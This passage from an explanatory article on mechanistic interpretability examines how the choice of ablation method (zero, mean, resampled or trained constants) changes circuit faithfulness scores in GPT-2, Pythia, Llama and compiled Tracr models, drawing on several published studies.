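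This test combines all three treatments. MLP layers 8 to 11 are kept as part of the circuit. Where the earlier MLP layers feed the late MLP layers or the logits, their outputs are replaced with those from the 01 prompt. Where they feed the circuit's heads, they are left running, because the heads receive all their inputs from the original prompt. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues traced those inputs too. They added MLP layers 0 to 3 and three first-layer heads, which prepare the start year at its own position, and the larger circuit scored 71.5%. They still left the heads' queries, which help determine where each head attends, running on the original prompt.

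Replacing the MLP layers outside a circuit can reveal that the circuit is missing one. On a related task, with prompts such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17", the original circuit recovered only 67.8% of the model's performance. Further path patching showed that the model also used MLP layer 7 and two more heads, and adding these to the circuit raised the recovery to 90.3%. The test could not have shown that MLP layer 7 was missing if every MLP layer had been exempt from replacement.

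### How much of the contrast comes from the tasks

On IOI, the answer is already in the prompt, and the name mover heads can copy it to the output. On the greater-than task, the prompt contains 32 and the model has to favour 33 to 99, so some component must turn one number into a range of others. The heads that Hanna and colleagues found do not do this, so MLP layers should be more prominent in the greater-than circuit than in the IOI circuit.

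But the methods would have produced some contrast anyway. Wang and colleagues' path patching treats MLP layers as part of the path between one head and the next, as Miller and colleagues point out. Under that rule, the greater-than circuit would also have contained only heads, and the effects of MLP layers 8 to 11 would have been attributed to those heads.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* allows a fairer comparison because it applied the same procedures to IOI and addition, with both heads and MLP layers eligible. It did not include greater-than. It scored components with EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that use gradients to approximate patching. For each prompt, it selected the top 10% of components, then kept those selected on at least half of the prompts. The table gives the share of each circuit's components that were MLP layers.

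| Model | Addition, EAP-IG | IOI, EAP-IG | Addition, RelP | IOI, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 95% | 61% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49% | 35% | 53% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35% | 29% | 34% | 26% |

IOI circuits have a smaller share of MLP layers than addition circuits in every comparison, which supports a real difference between the tasks. But every IOI circuit still includes MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, they are about 4% of all components but at least 35% of the IOI circuit. The scoring method can affect the MLP share far more than the task does, as the two IOI figures for Gemma 2 2B show.

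Results for single neurons also suggest that the tasks differ. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the MLP neurons in the addition circuit reduced the model's accuracy on addition to zero, while removing those in the IOI circuit had almost no effect on IOI. But the neurons that matter on IOI may vary from prompt to prompt, so a list of recurring neurons would miss them. These models are also larger than GPT-2 small, so their results can't show how much of the original contrast was due to method.

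### How the 87% changes with the test

Miller and colleagues repeated the IOI faithfulness test with one or more of its settings changed. They kept the circuit the same throughout.

| Change to the test | Effect on the share recovered |
|---|---|
| Resample from single ABC prompts instead of using their mean | Lower |
| Replace connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
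| Ablate at every token position instead of distinguishing the circuit's positions | Lower |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing the two averages | Substantially higher |

When the test replaces whole heads, a head inside the circuit can send its output to every later component, including through connections that the circuit does not list. Replacing individual connections blocks those extra routes. This raises the score, so the unlisted connections must on balance have been lowering it. When the test replaced connections and used the circuit's own token positions, the median recovery was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because that version of the test best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed.

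A recovery of 150% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it is not better than a recovery of 100%. The circuit has left out something that normally makes the full model favour that name less.

How results are averaged across prompts can change the measured recovery, even when the model stays the same. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 89%. Averaging the two prompts' separate percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which keeps prompts with a small logit difference from dominating the result but also hides how much prompts vary. In Miller and colleagues' tests, some prompts had recoveries of tens of thousands of per cent. The average was also higher when the subject's name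 came before the indirect object's in the sentence than when it came after.

MLP layers cannot cause all of this sensitivity. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, in a four-layer model with no MLP layers. When they replaced connections, the circuit scored much better with means than with resampled values. Distinguishing token positions sharply lowered its scores, the opposite of the effect on IOI. A researcher therefore can't correct a published score with a general rule about which settings raise it.

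### A sports circuit that scores zero under resampling

Miller and colleagues' third case involves recalling facts, where we would expect MLP layers to matter more. In 2023, Neel Nanda and three colleagues studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. Each prompt ends with a phrase such as "Phil Simms plays the sport of". The choices are football, baseball and basketball, and the model scores a point if it ranks the right sport above the other two. The corrupted prompt names an athlete from a different sport, such as Babe Ruth.

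Miller and colleagues kept the proposed circuit and replaced the connections outside it. The circuit gave some correct answers with mean values but none with resampled values. When they replaced everything, the model scored about 33% with means, which is what guessing would score, and 0% with resampled values, because the corrupted prompt always supplies the name of a wrong sport.

A circuit can score 0% and still contain information about the right sport. Suppose the circuit adds 2 to the logit of football, and the rest of the model, running on the Babe Ruth prompt, adds 3 to the logit of baseball. The model answers "baseball" every time. If the rest of the model is instead set to mean values that add the same amount to all three sports, the same circuit gives the right answer every time.

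Nanda and his colleagues were looking for where in the model factual recall happens and did not claim to have found everything the task needs, so Miller and colleagues say the 0% does not disprove the original hypothesis. It shows only that the circuit cannot outweigh the rest of the model when the rest is processing a different athlete. This is a much harder test than whether the circuit gives the right answer when the rest is neutral.

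### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so a disagreement between two tests could mean one of them is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore also used a tiny transformer whose weights the program Tracr compiled from a known algorithm. The model, X-Proportion, reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x".

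For the input y, x, z, x, w, the first MLP layer marks the letters 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. An attention head in the second layer averages the marks up to each position, which gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The head receives the marks through a connection from the MLP layer. It also has a direct connection from the input, from which it uses only each letter's position.

If the corrupted input is z, w, w, y, x, resampling the connection from the MLP layer gives the head the marks 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. This changes the output to 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5, so that connection belongs to the circuit. Resampling the direct connection brings in different letters, but the positions are still first to fifth and the head doesn't use the letters. The output stays the same, so the direct connection does not belong to the circuit.

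Zeroing the direct connection also removes the positions, so the head can no longer distinguish earlier letters from later ones. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation. Both answers are correct, because the connection is part of the circuit when the task includes working out the positions, but not when the test takes them as given.

This had already affected a comparison of circuit-finding algorithms. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic methods on two compiled models, one of which was X-Proportion. The methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but were judged against a circuit defined by zero ablation, so they seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues instead judged them against the circuit for resampling, and adapted two of them to work on connections rather than whole components. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

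As with the direct connection, whether an MLP layer in a trained model belongs to a circuit can depend on the ablation method. In Llama 2 7B, one MLP layer writes massive, nearly constant activations at the first token. Almost any circuit found with zero ablation would include this layer, but under resample ablation those activations would give no reason to include it.

### Why zeros can flatter a circuit

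In 2026, several studies repeated whole-circuit tests with more than one replacement value. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and looked for the components behind single predictions. The components were individual MLP neurons and attention-head channels, so a circuit could include only part of an MLP layer. Oskin first replaced the circuit to see whether the prediction changed, then kept only the circuit to see whether the prediction stayed the same.

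| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit replaced, prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Only circuit kept, prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The choice of replacement value makes a difference of 7 points when the circuit is replaced, but 30 points when everything else is replaced. One general reason is that keeping only a small circuit means replacing nearly the whole model.

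Oskin has a more specific explanation for the high score under zero ablation. Most of what this model writes to the residual stream pushes away from the token it finally predicts, and the total push against the token is about 20 times the net push in its favour. Suppose the contributions in favour add up to 21 and those against to 20, which leaves a net of 1. Zeroing everything outside a circuit that supplies only 3 of the 21 also removes the 20 against, so the total rises from 1 to 3. Mean and resampled outputs presumably preserve some of the contributions against the token, so the circuit has more to offset.

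This also affects one of Oskin's main results, that as few as eight components can produce a prediction. The search for them zeroed every other neuron and channel at the same position, and zeroing is the most favourable of the three replacements. The result is still not trivial, because eight random components never reproduced the prediction in 115 attempts.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a similar problem with attention heads in Llama models. It normally used mean ablation and repeated its tests with zeros as a check. With zeros, keeping only the circuit's heads in the 3-billion-parameter model preserved 64.0% of the full model's accuracy, while keeping only a comparison set labelled "near-zero" preserved 69.9%. Yet removing the circuit lowered accuracy by 16.0%, and removing the comparison set lowered it by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that the comparison set did well when kept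 alone because the zeros had removed other heads that were interfering with the answer, or because the model has redundant heads.

Zero ablation does not always make a circuit look better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) zeroed everything outside its circuits in models of several sizes. In models with at least 410 million parameters, the circuits' accuracy was 35% to 90% when it zeroed components at their source, but at most 0.5% when it zeroed individual connections. With mean ablation, the circuits kept an accuracy of 14% to 68% on the inputs used to find them.

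In that paper, the choice of replacement also affected whether circuits found on one group of inputs appeared specialised for that group. With resampled values, circuits did slightly better on their own group, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. The difference was not significant in any model when means were used, and it disappeared with zeros. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that the advantage depended on the resampled activations and was not evidence of real specialisation.

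Mean ablation can lower a circuit's score more than other replacements do when the circuit was found by another method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses paired resampling as its standard replacement, and its documentation-completion circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00 under mean ablation. A circuit for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that scored well under several replacements generally kept most of the model's connections, which is consistent with sensitivity growing with the amount replaced.

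### When zero and mean ablation agree

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* is the main example of agreement. It repeated its tests on five models and six tasks, first with zeros and then with means over corrupted prompts. It measured necessity by removing the circuit and comparing the result with the removal of a random set of the same size:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

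| Circuits | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 |

For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the drops in accuracy under zero ablation and mean ablation were strongly correlated (0.97). For circuits of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. A few differences between zero and mean ablation were larger than the averages. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the necessity of RelP neuron circuits was 0.49 under zero ablation and 0.36 under mean ablation.

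This agreement is consistent with Oskin's results, because in both studies the replacement value had little effect when the circuit itself was removed. It does not show that a circuit's score would stay the same across replacement values if a researcher kept the circuit and replaced the rest.

The random sets should also contain the same number of MLP layers as the circuits. This is impossible for some circuits in Gemma 2 2B. Its addition circuit includes 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers, which leaves only two for the random set, so the comparison partly measures the difference between losing MLP layers and losing heads. Switching from zero to mean ablation does not fix this.

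### Trained constants for a whole circuit

When optimal ablation replaces most of a model, it may have enough trained constants to make almost any circuit work. Li and Janson checked this by comparing random circuits with circuits chosen by a search. The table gives the loss under each type of ablation, where a lower loss means a closer match to the full model.

| Task and circuit | Mean | Random resample | Paired resample | Optimal |
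|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, random | 4.529 | 6.527 | 4.264 | 2.723 |
| IOI, chosen by search | 0.264 | 1.779 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Greater-than, random | 1.010 | 2.109 | 1.785 | 0.900 |
| Greater-than, chosen by search | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.029 |

The constants help random circuits, but not nearly enough to match the chosen ones. On IOI, a random circuit's loss under optimal ablation is still about 15 times that of the chosen circuit. Li and Janson conclude that the constants mostly bring out components that already do the task, and probably don't create new mechanisms.

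*MIB*, the interpretability benchmark, also uses trained constants to find circuits. It trains a constant for every component in advance and uses these constants in place of activations from a corrupted prompt, whereas Li and Janson train constants for the specific circuit they are evaluating. Each *MIB* constant is trained with the rest of the model intact, so constants that work well when a researcher replaces one component may work less well when the researcher replaces hundreds together.

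*MIB* also trains its constants to predict the correct tokens rather than to match the full model's predictions, so the constants can shift the output towards whichever answer is more common. A circuit search might then leave out an important MLP layer.
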